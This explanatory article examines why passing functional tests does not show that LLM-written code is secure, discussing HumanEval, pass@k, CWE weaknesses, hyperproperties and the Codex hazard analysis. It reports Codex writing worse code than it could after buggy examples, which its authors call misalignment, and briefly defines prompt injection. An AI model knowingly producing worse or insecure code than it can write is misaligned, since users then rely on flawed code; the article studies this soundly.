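# Is functional testing enough to show that code written by language models is secure?

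## What do a functional test and a security claim each say about a program?

Large language models learn to predict text, including source code, so they can write software. The usual way to test that software is to run it and compare the results with the right answers. This shows whether the code works. Whether it is secure, meaning that it holds up against someone who wants to abuse it, is a separate question. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies on improving generated code, treats correctness and security as two different things to measure, taking both from the nine product characteristics listed in ISO/IEC 25010, the international standard for software quality.

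This practice began with three models from 2020 to 2022. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) introduced OpenAI's GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. It was a general language model with 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and OpenAI had not trained it specifically to program. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) described Codex in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. Codex was a family of GPT models with up to 12 billion parameters that OpenAI trained further on 159 gigabytes of Python from GitHub, a site where programmers publish source code. A production version powered GitHub Copilot, an assistant that completes code in a programmer's editor. Narang and Chowdhery (2022) announced Google's PaLM in *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)*. It was a general model with 540 billion parameters, and only 5% of its training data was code. Google also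 trained a variant called PaLM-Coder on additional Python.

The test released with the first Codex is still in use, but the original services have shut down. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists shutdown dates of March 2023 for the Codex models (one of them, code-davinci-002, appears again under January 2024) and January 2024 for the base GPT-3 models. Google closed its PaLM API, an interface through which developers reached the model, in August 2024. OpenAI has since reused the name Codex for a software engineering agent, which it announced in a May 2025 note on its web page for the paper by Chen and colleagues.

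### Functional tests, specifications and oracles

A functional test checks that a program returns the expected result on a chosen input. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, divide a test into the input, the program, the output and the oracle, which is whatever determines if the output is right. Their running example is a function called `isLeapYear`. A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that years ending in 00 must be divisible by 400. Suppose the function returns false for 1900. The oracle can pass or fail that output only if it has some source for the fact that 1900 was not a leap year.

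The correct outputs are easy to determine for leap years, but for most real programs nobody knows them in advance, and working them out by hand takes a lot of work. Barr, Harman and colleagues surveyed ways around this problem in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*. A tester can state a condition that every correct output must meet, such as that any year a leap-year function accepts must be divisible by 4. A tester can also run two independent programs on the same input and treat a disagreement as a possible bug. An oracle, which is whatever decides whether an output is correct, can also be a tool that analyzes the code, a language model, or a person.

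Mughal and Bilal suggest asking what one would cite to defend any such verdict. The best thing to cite is often a specification, an explicit description of what the program should do, in formal logic or plain English. They reviewed studies of oracles that language models write or act as, and just over half of those studies reach a verdict without a specification.

A program is functionally correct if it does what its specification requires for every input the specification covers. A handful of tests cannot establish this. Suppose a programmer writes a leap-year function that accepts every year divisible by 4, forgetting the exception for century years. The function gives the right answer for 2023, 2024 and 2000. Only a test on a century year not divisible by 400, such as 1900, exposes the mistake.

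In code benchmarks, the standard problem sets researchers use to compare models, functional correctness means only that a program passes the finite set of functional tests that comes with the problem. A program can pass them and still be wrong. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, cites an audit of the 30 leading systems on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real issues from open-source projects. The audit found that about one in five of the patches counted as solutions were wrong, and that the test suites were too weak to catch them.

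### HumanEval and pass@k

HumanEval is the benchmark that Chen and colleagues built for Codex, and it uses the narrower meaning. It consists of 164 Python problems. The model receives a function's name and arguments together with a docstring, a short description that sits at the top of the function, and has to write the rest. Unit tests, which are functional tests of one small piece of a program, then check the result. There are 7.7 of them per problem on average. One problem asks for the sum of all the odd elements in even positions of a list, and its docstring gives examples: the list 5, 8, 7, 1 should yield 12. (Python counts positions from zero, so 5 and 7 qualify.)

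The team wrote all the problems by hand because Codex had trained on a large fraction of GitHub, where solutions to existing puzzles are easy to find. More than ten public repositories held answers to problems from the contest site Codeforces alone. Because code of unknown quality might do damage, the team also ran the generated programs in a sandbox, an environment sealed off from the rest of the computer, which did not affect the score.

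Researchers had mostly scored generated code by its similarity to a reference solution, often using BLEU, which measures overlapping word sequences. Chen and colleagues argued for tests instead, because many different programs do the same thing, so a correct answer can look nothing like the reference. In Codex's output, correct and incorrect programs had heavily overlapping BLEU scores, and wrong ones often scored higher than right ones. This evidence seems decisive against text similarity as a measure of whether code works.

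"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code", which introduced HumanEval, argues that perhaps the most convincing reason to judge generated code by tests is that human developers judge code that way too. Programmers who practise test-driven development write the tests first and count the program as done when it passes, and most teams want passing tests before they accept new code. This is a fair description of what developers do, but careful teams also review code and audit it for security, and HumanEval includes neither.

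A language model can give a different answer each time it receives the same problem, so its score has to be an estimate of a probability. Pass@k is the estimated chance that at least one of k generated samples passes the functional tests. To compute it, the tester generates n samples for a problem, with n at least as large as k, and counts the number c that pass. Then

pass@k = the average over all problems of 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

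where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The denominator counts all the ways to draw k samples from the n. The numerator counts the draws that contain only failures, which have to come from the n−c samples that did not pass. The fraction is therefore the chance of drawing nothing but failures, and one minus the fraction is the chance of at least one success.

If 3 of 10 samples for a problem pass (n = 10, c = 3), then for k = 1, 7/10 of the possible draws fail, so pass@1 is 0.30, the share of samples that passed. For k = 5, C(7, 5) = 21 of the C(10, 5) = 252 possible draws contain only failures. That is about 0.08 of them, so pass@5 is about 0.92. Chen and colleagues show that it is biased to treat each draw as an independent 30% chance, which here would give 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.83. They used the full formula, with 200 samples per problem.

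The same model produced both the 0.30 at pass@1 and the 0.92 at pass@5. Pass@5 assumes that someone generates five programs and already has tests to pick out a good one, so pass@1 is the relevant figure for a programmer who accepts a single suggestion without tests. The average also hides large differences between problems. The largest Codex model had an estimated 0.17 chance of solving the list problem above with one sample, and a 0.005 chance on a problem about decoding a scrambled string.

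The count c includes every program that passes the tests, whether or not an attacker could break it. Some later metrics keep the formula but count only samples that also pass security tests. HumanEval no longer separates the best models, which score 95% or more according to *Vibe Coding*, whereas Codex solved under a third of the problems at the first attempt. Kadam treats even HumanEval+, which has many more tests per problem, as useful only for comparison with earlier work.

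### Security properties, attackers and weaknesses

A security property is a statement about what an attacker must not be able to do or learn. For example, a website might have a function that sends visitors the files they request from one shared folder. A functional test requests `notes.txt` and checks that the right contents come back. The security property is that no request can return a file from outside the folder. This covers every possible request, including ones no honest visitor would type, such as a name containing `../`, which means "go up one folder" in a file path. Other security properties concern something besides the returned value. For instance, the time a password check takes should not reveal how many characters of a guess were right.

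A security claim means little unless it specifies the attacker. MITRE, the American non-profit that maintains a widely used catalogue of software flaws, defines an attacker in its *CWE Glossary* as an actor who tries to reach behaviour or resources beyond what the product intends for that actor. An attacker model specifies what the attacker of a particular program can see, what they can change and which secrets they lack. In one common model, the adversary-in-the-middle, the attacker controls a machine on the route between two parties, such as a router, and can read and possibly alter what they send each other.

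The same code can be secure under one threat model and insecure under another. If only the owner of a computer runs the file function, on files she could open anyway, `../` gives her no additional access. If the function runs behind a public web page, a stranger may be able to use `../` to read the site's passwords.

MITRE defines a weakness as a condition that could, under certain circumstances, contribute to a vulnerability. It defines a vulnerability as a flaw resulting from a weakness that an attacker can exploit, with harm to confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (nobody alters data without permission) or availability (the service keeps running). The missing check on `../` is a weakness wherever it occurs, and it becomes a vulnerability in a product where an attacker can reach it and do harm.

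The catalogue is the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which gives each type of weakness a number. The file example is CWE-22. OpenSSF's *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)* entry distinguishes these types from specific flaws in specific products, which receive CVE identifiers once they are public. CWE entries vary in breadth, from "Incorrect Calculation" (CWE-682) to the misuse of one operator on one kind of variable (CWE-467), so two tools can label the same line of code with different numbers.

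In SQL injection (CWE-89), as MITRE describes it, a program reads text from a user, fails to check it properly for dangerous characters, and inserts it into a command written in SQL, the language programs use to query databases. When the program sends the command, the database server executes the attacker's text as part of it. The same code runs normally on ordinary input, such as a surname made up only of letters.

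Security testing also has an oracle problem, arguably a worse one than functional testing has. A HumanEval docstring specifies what the function should return. The security equivalent would be a security policy, the set of behaviours that a product permits, but MITRE notes that this policy is generally implicit in the code or in the programmer's assumptions. Security testers therefore have to get the rules from somewhere else. MITRE also discourages using the word "insecure" on its own in the names of its entries, because it doesn't indicate the actual error.

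### Keys, nonces and other cryptographic terms

Cryptography has unusually well-established rules, but a programmer still has to know them. Encryption turns a readable message, the plaintext, into a ciphertext that should mean nothing to anyone without the key. The key is a secret string of bits, commonly 128 or 256 bits long. The encryption method is normally public, so security depends on the attacker neither having the key nor being able to guess it.

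AES, the standard cipher, works on blocks of 16 bytes, and a cipher mode is a rule for applying it to longer messages. The simplest mode, ECB (electronic codebook), is the standard example of a bad choice because it encrypts every block separately under the same key, so identical blocks of plaintext become identical blocks of ciphertext. Even without the key, anyone who sees the ciphertext can tell which blocks of the message match, and a picture encrypted with ECB can still show its outlines.

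Better modes add an input that changes with each message, often a nonce, which is a value that a program must never use twice with the same key. The nonce does not have to be secret. In counter mode, for example, the cipher uses the key and the nonce to generate a long run of random-looking bits called the keystream. It then combines the keystream with the message by XOR, a bitwise operation that undoes itself when repeated. If the nonce repeats under the same key, so does the keystream. An eavesdropper can then XOR the two ciphertexts, which cancels the keystream and leaves the XOR of the two messages. An eavesdropper who knows one message can use this to read the other, at least up to the length of the shorter message.

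Counter mode hides a message but does not protect it from changes, because flipping one bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the plaintext. An adversary-in-the-middle who knows where the amount appears in a payment order can alter it without learning the key. Authenticated encryption hides a message and detects tampering. It attaches a tag, a short check value that depends on the key and the ciphertext, and the receiving program rejects any message whose tag does not match. AES-GCM, a common form, combines counter mode with such a tag. It still needs a fresh nonce for each message, because an attacker may be able to forge valid tags after a nonce is repeated.

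Keys and some nonces come from a random number generator, and the intended use determines which generator is suitable. MITRE contrasts choosing a greeting message at random with generating a strong cryptographic key. Python's `random` module is fine for greetings. Its numbers look evenly spread, but someone who sees 624 consecutive 32-bit outputs can work out all the ones that follow. Secure randomness means that an attacker cannot predict the next value even after seeing earlier ones, and Python provides it in a separate module called `secrets`. AES will accept a key of the right length from either module.

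## Why can a program pass every functional test and still be insecure?

A program with a predictable AES key still encrypts and decrypts messages correctly, so it passes any test of whether a message comes back intact. Functional tests can miss security flaws because they try too few inputs, because the program returns exactly what the specification asks for, or because the problem is not in the returned value. Testing more inputs would help only in the first case.

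### Tests try a few inputs, and an attacker can choose any

A small set of tests can overstate even functional correctness. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) measured this effect for HumanEval in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* They counted an average of 9.6 tests per problem, compared with the 7.7 that Chen and colleagues gave, though four problems with over 100 automatic checks each pull their average up. They then built an extended version, HumanEval+, with an average of 764.1 tests per problem.

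The testing tool EvalPlus prompted ChatGPT with a reference solution to each problem to get inputs that might cause trouble. It then altered these inputs, for example by adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list, to produce about 1,000 more. A generated program failed if its output differed from the reference solution's. One problem was to return the elements two lists have in common, in sorted order. ChatGPT's function sorted the elements and then turned them into a Python set, a data type that does not keep its contents in order. The function passed every original test but failed on a new input in which both lists were 6, 8, 1.

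Liu and colleagues tested 26 models, and almost all the scores fell on the new tests. GPT-4 dropped from 88.4% to 76.2%. Among the models that the team sampled 200 times per problem, pass@1 fell by up to 19.3% in relative terms and pass@100 by up to 28.9%. Two open models, WizardCoder-CodeLlama and Phind-CodeLlama, scored no better than ChatGPT on the original tests but beat it on the new ones. The team also rewrote HumanEval's reference solutions and found defects in 18 of the originals, or 11%. One solution, meant to check dates, rejected 31 December 1999 because it was missing a pair of brackets, and none of the original tests caught the error.

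The choice of tests seems to matter more than their number. Liu and colleagues cut HumanEval+ to about 16 tests per problem, partly by keeping tests that had caught wrong programs from other models. GPT-4 still scored only 78.0%. The EvalPlus project later gave MBPP, another set of Python problems, 35 times as many tests.

Larger tasks have the same problem. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) audited SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that people had checked. Stronger tests found errors in 2,184 of the 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, or about one in five. The top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped from first place to fifth.

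In one of these tasks, the code passes a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The correct patch converts the password to text first. The original test tried only the password `secret`, which is already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed, even though they fail when the password is a number. To find gaps like this, Yu and colleagues had a language model write patches that were wrong but passed the existing tests, and then write new tests to reject them.

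The figure of one in five may be somewhat too high, since language models also judged which of these trial patches were really wrong. Tests can also reject a correct patch because it differs from the reference in some detail, which *SWEPatchTest* (2026) calls solution bias. Yu and colleagues tried to remove this bias from their tests, but they may not have caught every case. Still, *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) similarly found, by manually inspecting model-written versions of 212 changes to open-source projects, that a high pass rate did not guarantee correct code.

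All of these are ordinary bugs, but an attacker makes the sampling problem much worse. Suppose a flaw appears on one input in a million. A set of 764 random tests has less than a 0.1% chance of triggering it, and honest users might trigger it so rarely that nobody minds. An attacker who has read the code can enter that input deliberately.

*CWEval* (2025), a benchmark that tests generated code for both functionality and security, includes a function that should accept web addresses only if they belong to a given site, such as `example.com`. An obvious solution is to check whether the site name in the address ends with `example.com`. This correctly accepts `shop.example.com` and rejects a site with an unrelated name, so it passes ordinary tests. But it also accepts `attack-example.com`, a different site that an attacker could register. In this case, adding one such address to the tests would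 have exposed the flaw.

### The specification may not mention security

In other cases the tester could try every possible input and the program would still pass. Writing to a log file is a good example. Many programs record events in a log, one per line, and administrators read it later to find out what happened. Consider this Python function:

```
def log_line(timestamp, msg):
    return f"[{timestamp}] Received: {msg}"
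```

The `f` makes Python replace each name in braces with its value. Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, found code like the second line in the output of models from several developers. The function passes an ordinary test that calls it with the time `09:14` and the message `hello` and checks that it returns `[09:14] Received: hello`.

Now suppose a user sends a message that consists of `hello`, a line break, and then the text `[09:15] Received: please delete my account`. The program adds this to the log:

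```
[09:14] Received: hello
[09:15] Received: please delete my account
```

In log injection (CWE-117), an attacker can make one message appear in a log as two entries, and nothing in the file distinguishes the forged entry from a real one. MITRE's *CWE-117* describes a web application that expects a number and logs any input it cannot read as one. The input `twenty-one` produces a single accurate line. If an attacker adds encoded line breaks and more text, the log gets an extra line saying that a user called `badguy` has logged out. According to MITRE, attackers can use forged entries to cover their tracks or to make someone else look guilty. If another program processes the log automatically, they may be able to break that program or get it to run their commands.

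If the specification only requires the function to write the time in brackets, "Received:" and the message, in that order, then even a test message with a line break would not reveal the flaw, because the two-line output is correct. The function meets this specification for every input, so it is functionally correct in the full sense of the term as well as in the narrow sense that benchmarks use. The specification leaves out the security property, which is that each call must add exactly one entry.

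A programmer can fix the function by making it write each line break as the two visible characters `\n`. OpenSSF recommends this even in programs that also check usernames and other input before logging it, and prefers logs in a structured format such as JSON. The fix changes the output, so the secure function would fail a functional test that expects a two-line message back unchanged, while the insecure one would pass.

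CWEval uses this kind of omission deliberately. Its task descriptions call for operations that affect security without mentioning security. Each of its 119 tasks comes with two reference programs, one that passes both the functional and the security tests and one that passes only the functional tests. The second program shows that, on every task, code can pass the functional tests and still be insecure. CWEval doesn't measure how often this happens in everyday programming, because its developers picked tasks where it does.

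### Some security properties compare several runs

The log example involves one bad output on one input. Violations of some other security properties can be detected only by comparing several runs of the program, because no single output is bad on its own.

Clarkson and Schneider (2009) set out a theory of these properties in *Hyperproperties*. They model a run as a trace, the sequence of states a system goes through, and the system as the set T of all its possible traces. A trace property is a set P of acceptable traces, and the system satisfies it if all its traces are acceptable, or T ⊆ P. One of their examples is the rule that a system may not write to the network after reading from a file. A tester can check this one run at a time, and a single bad run proves a violation. Access control is also a trace property, so much of security fits this simpler form.

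Noninterference cannot be judged from a single run. It applies to systems in which some users have a high clearance and others a low one, and it requires that commands from high users have no effect on what low users observe. Checking a run therefore means comparing it with another run in which the high users did nothing. To cover such policies, Clarkson and Schneider define a hyperproperty as a set H of sets of traces, where each set of traces represents a system that the policy allows. A system with the set of traces T satisfies the hyperproperty if T ∈ H. Noninterference allows only systems in which every trace t has a matching trace t′ that contains no input from high users and looks the same to low users.

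A simpler relative of this definition is enough for a program P that takes a public input l and a secret s, and returns a result that anyone can see. The secret should make no difference:

P(l, s₁) = P(l, s₂) for every l, s₁ and s₂

A functional test checks whether P(l, s) equals an expected value for one choice of l and s. Suppose one program always outputs 1 and another outputs a secret bit. If the secret is 1 during the test, both programs output 1, so no expected value can distinguish them. Running each program with the secret set to 0 and then to 1 does distinguish them.

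Clarkson and Schneider describe a technique called self-composition, which turns this comparison into an ordinary check. It combines the program with a copy in which every variable is renamed, so that x becomes x′. The two halves start with equal public values, but their secrets can be anything. If the public values are always equal at the end too, the secrets did not affect them. This final equality is a trace property of the combined program, even though the original question was about two runs.

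Revealing a security violation can take more than two runs. Suppose a system splits a secret into k shares, all of which are needed to reconstruct it, and outputs one share per run. Each run is harmless by itself, but the secret is lost once the runs have together output all k shares. Clarkson and Schneider use the term k-safety for hyperproperties whose violation can always be shown with at most k runs, and they prove that one can always check them as an ordinary property of k copies of the system running side by side.

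### Time, randomness and the surrounding system

Functional tests usually don't measure how long a program takes, but an attacker may. Suppose a password check compares a guess with the real password letter by letter and stops at the first mistake. It always returns the right answer, but it takes slightly longer for each correct letter at the start of the guess. There are 26⁸, or about 209 billion, possible passwords of eight lower-case letters. If the timing reveals when each letter is right, the attacker needs at most 26 guesses per position, or 208 in total. Tools that look for such leaks therefore examine how a program's running time depends on its secrets, rather than whether its answers are right.

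Slowness can also be a security problem. Santos de Moura and colleagues describe a text-search task for which earlier models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek used a plain text search. The newest ones treated the user's search term as a regular expression, a pattern that describes the text to match. In many regular expression libraries, some patterns take exponentially longer as the text grows, and here the attacker supplies both the pattern and the text. The program can find every match correctly in the functional tests and still hang when someone sends it a malicious request. For this reason, CWEval's security tests check running time, memory access and side effects as well as output.

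Randomness is hard to test for a different reason, because no single value is wrong. A good generator of 256-bit keys produces a key of all zeros as often as any other key. Security depends on whether the next value is predictable. Checking that many values look evenly spread does not show this, because values from Python's `random` module also look evenly spread but are predictable. Clarkson and Schneider give a simpler example of a statistical requirement, that the mean response time over all runs must be below one second. No single run can show whether a program meets this requirement.

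Elsayed, Fulton and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code*, point out that the compiler for Rust, a language known for its strict checks, can confirm that a nonce has the right length but not whether two calls use the same one. A program with a single fixed nonce compiles, encrypts a message and decrypts it again without error. It can also pass a test that compares the ciphertext with a stored expected value. A program that chooses a fresh nonce each time will fail that test, because its ciphertext is different on every run.

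Security can also depend on code outside the program. Many web services give each user a signed token and check the signature when the token comes back. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that insecure programs in C, Go and JavaScript checked the signature with the right key but accepted any algorithm from HMAC, a family of methods for computing such signatures. Almost all of the models' Python programs avoided this mistake, largely because the Python library won't read a token unless the programmer specifies which algorithms to accept.

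The log function is similar, since its safety depends on the program that reads the log. MITRE warns that this program may assume a different character encoding from the one used to write the log, and so treat as special a sequence that the log function treated as harmless. A test of the function alone cannot detect this mismatch.

### Would a complete specification make security part of correctness?

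One could object that much of this is the fault of the specification rather than of testing. If the specification of the log function required each call to add exactly one entry, the forged entry would be an ordinary bug that a single functional test could catch. In the web address example, the specification already excludes `attack-example.com`, so we can see that the program is wrong without a separate idea of security.

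In principle, every insecure program would be incorrect under a complete enough specification. Clarkson and Schneider show that hyperproperties can express any property of a system's behaviour if the system can be described as a set of traces, which can include timing and probability. The specification would need to contain all the right hyperproperties for the right attacker.

But even a complete list of permitted outputs would not be enough. Specifications usually leave some choices open, and programmers normally count a program as correct if it does only what the specification permits. They often work by refinement, which means removing choices step by step until a computer can run the result. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a system that arbitrarily chooses whether to output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Its possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so it satisfies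 the policy that possible outputs do not depend on secrets. If a programmer then removes the first two choices, the system still does only what the original could have done, but it now reveals the secret every time. As Kestrel Institute's *Hyperproperties Project* notes, ordinary refinement can turn a secure system into an insecure one.

Refinement is still safe for some hyperproperties, because removing possible traces from a system that satisfies them cannot make it violate them. One example is observational determinism, which roughly requires runs that start out looking the same to low users to keep looking the same.

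The objection also applies only to functional correctness in the full sense, and gives little support for treating a benchmark score as evidence of security. Before any test could check the security requirements, someone would have to identify them and write them down, which is most of the difficulty.

### A security test is still a test

Security testers face the same sampling problem, because they also run a program only on chosen inputs. For example, a log function might remove the usual line break character and pass its security test, but leave in another character that a particular log reader treats as a new line. MITRE similarly warns programmers that a list of known bad inputs is likely to miss at least one. Santos de Moura and colleagues therefore call a program that passes its functional tests "functionally plausible", and by "secure" they mean only that it passes a set of targeted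 security tests.

So passing a security test is fairly weak evidence that a program is secure, and the difference between security tests and functional tests is smaller than it may seem. A functional test can become a security test if the tester picks an attacker's input and knows how the program should respond. Failing a security test is much more informative, because it shows the program behaving insecurely on a specific input.

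Testing can also check properties of several runs. Kinder argued in *Hypertesting* for automated tests of hyperproperties when methods for this were still at an early stage. *Hypertesting of Programs* (2024) later presented a general method, including a measure of how thoroughly a set of tests covers a hyperproperty. Its two tools generate tests for noninterference. HyperFuzz uses fuzzing, which runs a program on many automatically generated inputs, and HyperEvo uses search algorithms. These tests have to compare runs with each other, not just one output with one expected value.

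Some hyperproperties are even harder to test. Generalized noninterference, a version for systems that can behave in more than one way on the same input, requires that, for any two runs, there is a possible third run that combines the secret inputs of one with everything that users without access to the secrets see in the other. A tester who finds the first two runs but no third has not shown a violation, because the third may be possible but not have happened yet. Correnson, Niessen and colleagues point out in *Finding ∀∃ Hyperbugs using Symbolic Execution* that refuting such a property requires a proof that no suitable run exists.

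## What did the developers of Codex, GPT-3 and PaLM test, and what do developers report now?

Chen and colleagues at OpenAI published mostly functional scores for Codex in 2021. They also reviewed the ways Codex could cause harm and ran a small security test on code that sets up encryption. In an appendix, they listed noninterference, a security property defined by comparing several runs of a program, among the things a code-writing model should be able to reason about, and they promised results in a later paper.

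### Codex's functional scores

With one sample per problem, the largest Codex model, which has 12 billion parameters, solved 28.8% of the problems in HumanEval. A GPT-3 model of the same size, not the 175-billion-parameter version, solved 0%, so the comparison mainly shows the effect of training on code. GPT-J, an open model half the size of the largest Codex whose training data included about 8% code from GitHub, solved 11.4%.

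OpenAI then trained Codex further on correct standalone functions, which raised the score to 37.7%. The team took the training problems from programming contests and open-source projects, and kept a problem only if at least one of 100 Codex samples passed its tests. Functional tests therefore helped select the training data as well as score the model. Chen and colleagues describe no filter for insecure code, either for these problems or for the original 159 gigabytes of Python.

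The further-trained model solved 77.5% of the problems when it generated 100 samples for each and the team used unit tests to find one that passed. For uses without tests, such as autocomplete, the team also tried choosing the sample with the highest average probability per token (a short piece of text), as assigned by the model. This solved only 44.5%. Someone who wanted a secure program from the 100 samples would similarly need security tests to find it.

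Codex also did worse on longer instructions. When Chen and colleagues chained together simple steps, such as converting text to lower case or removing every third character, the pass rate fell by a factor of two to three with each added step. Another prompt asked for several operations, including subtracting 4 from both `x` and `w`, and Codex left `w` unchanged. Security requirements also make a prompt longer, so Codex might have dropped some of them too, though the team did not test this.

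### The hazard analysis

Chen and colleagues warn that Codex can suggest code that looks right but does not do what the user intended, and that this could particularly affect novices. They recommend that a qualified person review the code before running or trusting it. They analyze the paper's research models and do not fully assess the safety of any product, such as Copilot.

Most of the Codex team's security experiments tested whether the model could help attackers. Codex struggled to write inputs for SQL injection but easily wrote code that encrypts every file in a folder and its subfolders, a component of ransomware. The team concluded that Codex did not make malware much easier to develop. Codex was also poor at finding vulnerabilities. It did worse than even rudimentary static analysis tools, which search source code for insecure patterns without running it, and the team found no case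 in which it did better. They expected sufficiently capable models to eventually excel at finding flaws that depend on context, such as a missing permission check.

One experiment tested whether Codex would suggest unsafe packages. Python programs often import packages that other people have published, and attackers sometimes publish a malicious package under a slight misspelling of a popular name, which is called typosquatting. Codex rarely suggested vulnerable or malicious packages overall, but when the team typed the beginning of a misspelled name that a malicious package had once used, Codex completed it. A functional test might miss this, because a malicious package can also do the job the programmer wanted.

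### The test of encryption code

Chen and colleagues expected Codex to write some insecure code, because some of the public code it was trained on is insecure. To study this, they gave Codex models of several sizes five prompts for code that calls a cryptographic library, based on a database of Python vulnerabilities from the code-analysis company SonarSource. They generated about 30,000 samples, then removed some that they expected to fail when run, since models of different sizes differ in how often their code runs.

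Each prompt asked for an RSA key or an AES context, which is an AES cipher set up with a key and a mode. RSA encryption uses two keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it. The public key includes a very large number, and an attacker who could factor that number could work out the private key. The length of an RSA key is the length of this number, so RSA keys have to be much longer than AES keys.

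The team counted a sample as "clearly insecure" if its RSA key was shorter than 2048 bits or if it used AES in ECB mode, which reveals repeated blocks. They chose these two criteria because cryptographers broadly agree that programmers should avoid such settings, and because a program can check for them automatically. For example, both of these lines of Python would count as clearly insecure:

```
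rsa_key = RSA.generate(1024)
cipher = AES.new(aes_key, AES.MODE_ECB)
```

Both lines also work, so a program that uses them would pass a test of whether a message comes back intact.

Codex models of various sizes frequently used clearly insecure settings. Chen and colleagues show the rates in a chart but describe them in the text only as "a significant fraction of cases", so the paper has no headline security figure to compare with the 28.8%.

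They also caution that the remaining samples were not necessarily secure. Suppose a model replaced the second line above with this one, which uses counter mode:

```
cipher = AES.new(aes_key, AES.MODE_CTR, nonce=b"12345678")
```

This passes the check because it does not use ECB. But the nonce is fixed, so it repeats when the program encrypts a second message with the same key. The check would also miss a key from a predictable random number generator. Chen and colleagues thought their figures probably understated the true rate of bad settings, because security standards change over time.

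Thirty thousand samples from five prompts show fairly precisely how Codex handled those five requests, but they provide little evidence about others. The test excluded code that would probably crash but didn't include functional tests of the rest, so the results can't show how often a program that worked correctly also had insecure settings.

Chen and colleagues found no robust trend in the rate of insecure encryption settings across a more than tenfold range of model sizes. The functional score on HumanEval rose from 16.2% for the Codex model with 679 million parameters to 28.8% for the one with 12 billion. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that better functional scores did not come with safer encryption code.

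### Did Codex lack the ability to write secure code?

Chen and colleagues took the lack of a trend as a sign that the insecure settings were an alignment problem. Informally, they call a model misaligned if it can do what the user wants but does something else, and merely incompetent if it can't do what the user wants. More precisely, a misaligned model outputs B when the user would prefer A, even though it can output A and can distinguish situations where the user wants A from those where the user wants B.

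OpenAI trained Codex to predict how existing code continues, so if the code so far looks careless, the most likely continuation may be more careless code, even if the model could write something better. A larger model would predict more accurately, but the code it predicts would not necessarily be more secure.

The team tested this idea with ordinary bugs. They wrote a subtly wrong solution to each of 30 HumanEval problems, with mistakes common on GitHub, such as counting one item too many. They then gave Codex new problems preceded by three correct solutions, three buggy ones or none. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy solutions than after the correct ones, and the gap grew with model size. Telling it to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little. Codex was evidently able to write better code than it did after the buggy solutions, since it did so after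 the correct ones.

This is decent evidence that Codex imitated bugs in its prompt. But for the encryption test, Chen and colleagues do not report what happened when a prompt contained secure examples or asked explicitly for secure settings. The trend could also be flat because none of the models had learned which settings were safe. The paper's explanation is plausible, but the encryption results alone don't establish it, and Chen and colleagues wrote only that the results suggest it. They called for a larger study of common vulnerabilities.

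Training more capable models might solve the problem if the models didn't know enough, but if they were imitating insecure code, developers would have to change what the models learn to imitate. Chen and colleagues suggest removing buggy and insecure code from the training data, or labelling the data by quality and then asking the trained model for high-quality code. Another option is to train on people's ratings of the code, with testing and formal verification tools to help the raters. Formal verification is a machine-checked proof that a program meets a stated specification. Chen and colleagues thought that future models might learn to write more secure code than the average developer, but considered this far from certain.

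### GPT-3 and PaLM

GPT-3's ability to write code got much less systematic attention at first. *On the malicious use of large language models like GPT-3* (Fernick, 2021), a post for the security company NCC Group, describes the original GPT-3 paper's evaluation as a set of language benchmarks. OpenAI ran them with no worked examples in the prompt, with one, or with as many as would fit, typically 10 to 100. The paper's discussion of wider effects covers misuse, bias and energy use. According to Fernick, the word "security" appears in it only once, in an analogy that applies methods from computer security to other kinds of threat.

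Much of the early evidence that GPT-3 could program came from its users. Fernick lists several of their demonstrations, including one that turned a plain English description of a web page into layout code and another that turned questions about a database into SQL queries. OpenAI's researchers noticed that GPT-3 could write simple Python programs from docstrings, and Chen and colleagues give this as a reason for developing Codex.

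These successes don't contradict the 0% on HumanEval. A demonstration covers only tasks someone chose to show, while the benchmark score covers every problem in a fixed set and was for a smaller model with one attempt at each. Neither result shows whether the code is secure. A person watching a demonstration sees whether the web page looks right, and a model that solves no problems produces no working programs to examine for flaws.

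Google evaluated PaLM's code more systematically. In their announcement, Narang and Chowdhery report that PaLM performed about as well as the 12-billion-parameter Codex after training on one-fiftieth as much Python. PaLM did this from a few examples in the prompt, whereas OpenAI had trained Codex specifically on code. They attribute the result to PaLM's size, since larger models seem to transfer more of what they learn from other programming languages and ordinary text. The coding tasks they name include HumanEval and translation between programming languages.

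PaLM's developers also tested PaLM-Coder, the version with extra Python training, on DeepFix, a set of broken C programs. The task is to make each program compile, meaning that the computer can translate it into a form that it can run. PaLM-Coder got 82.1% of the programs to compile, compared with 71.7% for the previous best system. Compiling is a weaker standard than passing functional tests, because a program can compile and still give wrong answers. A model could even make some programs compile by deleting the line that caused the error. If that line was a password check, the program would then let anyone in.

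The announcement contains no security score for PaLM's code. Narang and Chowdhery discuss the risks of language models in general terms, say Google analysed PaLM's training data and outputs for biases and risks, and call for research on guardrails against malicious use.

### Security in more recent model reports

CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, warned in 2024 that benchmarks for code-writing models often measure whether the code works but not whether it is secure. It was concerned that this could encourage developers to put function ahead of security in training. Developers now publish far more about security than they did for Codex, but most of it is about attacks on the model or attacks made with its help.

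The word "secure" can be confusing, as in Google's model card for Gemini 3, a model from late 2025. According to the technology news site VentureBeat, the card calls Gemini 3 "our most secure model yet" and cites its greater resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, such as a web page. A model could resist all such attacks and still write code that uses an RSA key too short to be secure. It is unclear from the quotation whether Google also scores the security of the code its models write.

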